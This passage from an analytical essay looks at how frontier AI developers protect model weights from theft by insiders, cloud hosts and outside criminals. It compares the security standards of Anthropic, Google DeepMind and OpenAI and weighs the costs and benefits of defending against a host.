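The industry-wide recommendations go further and include security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could help expert teams make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate research in important fields. Anthropic says it can't commit to following them if its competitors don't. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

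For models that could automate research, Anthropic also recommends that developers restrict their own insiders, including the chief executive. The recommendation mentions employees and contractors, but not the staff of cloud companies. The ASL-3 standard had excluded sophisticated insiders from its scope since May 2025. A promise to maintain that standard therefore doesn't settle the 2025 dispute over whether a cloud company's executives count as insiders.

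Anthropic also says that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime needn't treat each other as threats to their weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models, so such a regime could cover them. If it did, a developer might meet Anthropic's recommended standard without defending its weights from its host. Anthropic doesn't discuss this case, so this is an inference from its wording.

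The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that nothing in the new policy is a commitment, because Anthropic can change it at any time and judges for itself whether its safety arguments are strong. This seems slightly too harsh, since the company says it will keep protections at least as strong as its current ones and publish regular risk reports. But outsiders can't enforce any of this. Anthropic describes the contents of its separate safety roadmap as public goals rather than "hard commitments". According to thezvi, the roadmap sets 1 July 2027 as the target for a broad improvement in security.

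The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also used RAND's levels, recommending roughly SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Google DeepMind runs its models mainly in Google's own data centres, so most of the staff it has to guard against work for its parent company.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and required stronger security controls for models that reached "High" capability. OpenAI rents computing from several companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, so it faces much the same question about its hosts as Anthropic does.

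The best independent estimate of developers' progress by then comes from Thiergart, who said in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have started on parts of SL4 and some were much further behind. If she was right, most leading models then lacked full protection against malicious insiders, let alone against a provider's executives.

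This was an informal judgement, because companies don't publish their security levels. As co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, Thiergart talks to many of the people involved, though she also has a reason to stress how much work remains. Developers have had a year and a half to improve since then.

### When outside criminals are the bigger threat

Some developers may reasonably decide not to defend a model against its host. A criminal in another country has no access to a memory bus and usually has easier options. For example, an expensive cage around the servers would not have prevented the breach RAND describes at LastPass, a password manager company. That breach began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee hadn't installed the update.

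Two leading models, Meta's first Llama model and one from the French company Mistral, had leaked by early 2024. Both developers had given copies to outsiders for research or early testing. thezvi says there are no reports of serious attempts to steal model weights, but suspects that capable thieves may be holding back because their method might work only once.

For models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic focuses on the threat from individuals and fairly small teams. These attackers would be more likely to trick an employee than to recruit a data-centre technician. Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over other companies' applications and software updates.

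Leaving the cloud could also make a small developer less safe. RAND advises companies with modest security budgets to rely on established products and large providers, because systems they build themselves are likely to contain new mistakes. A start-up that moved its model to its own servers in a locked data-center cage might keep out the cloud provider's operators, but a badly configured login page could let a criminal in.

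As an example with invented figures, suppose a developer would lose $5 billion if someone stole its weights, and the extra defence against its host costs $100 million a year. The defence would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of theft by more than two percentage points. The $5 billion leaves out harm to other people, which the developer might never have to pay for.

The commercial value of stolen weights also falls quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, according to RAND. At that rate, and with computing prices unchanged, matching it two years later would cost just under $10 million. A large cloud company could easily afford to train its own version instead of risking a crime. It could also train a cheaper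 imitation on the hosted model's answers, though this might break the developer's terms.

This argument is weakest for a new model that is far ahead of its rivals, since a thief would want it immediately. It also doesn't cover models whose weights could help someone kill large numbers of people, because those weights stay dangerous after they lose their commercial value. For these models, the developer has to consider that some of the provider's staff may work for a foreign government, even if it trusts the provider's executives completely.

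Some experts RAND interviewed thought its SL3 measures could secure weights against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't expect one level to suit everything a company owns. For example, they suggest a developer might protect its weights at the fourth level and its research ideas at the second.

A developer can make the same distinction between models. It could offer an older, less dangerous model in dozens of ordinary cloud regions and accept that a determined host could steal it. It could keep its newest model at a few sites with confidential computing, its own key service and its own list of processors. If theft of that model could cause mass deaths, a cage or a specially built site would be easier to justify, even if some customers had to wait for access.
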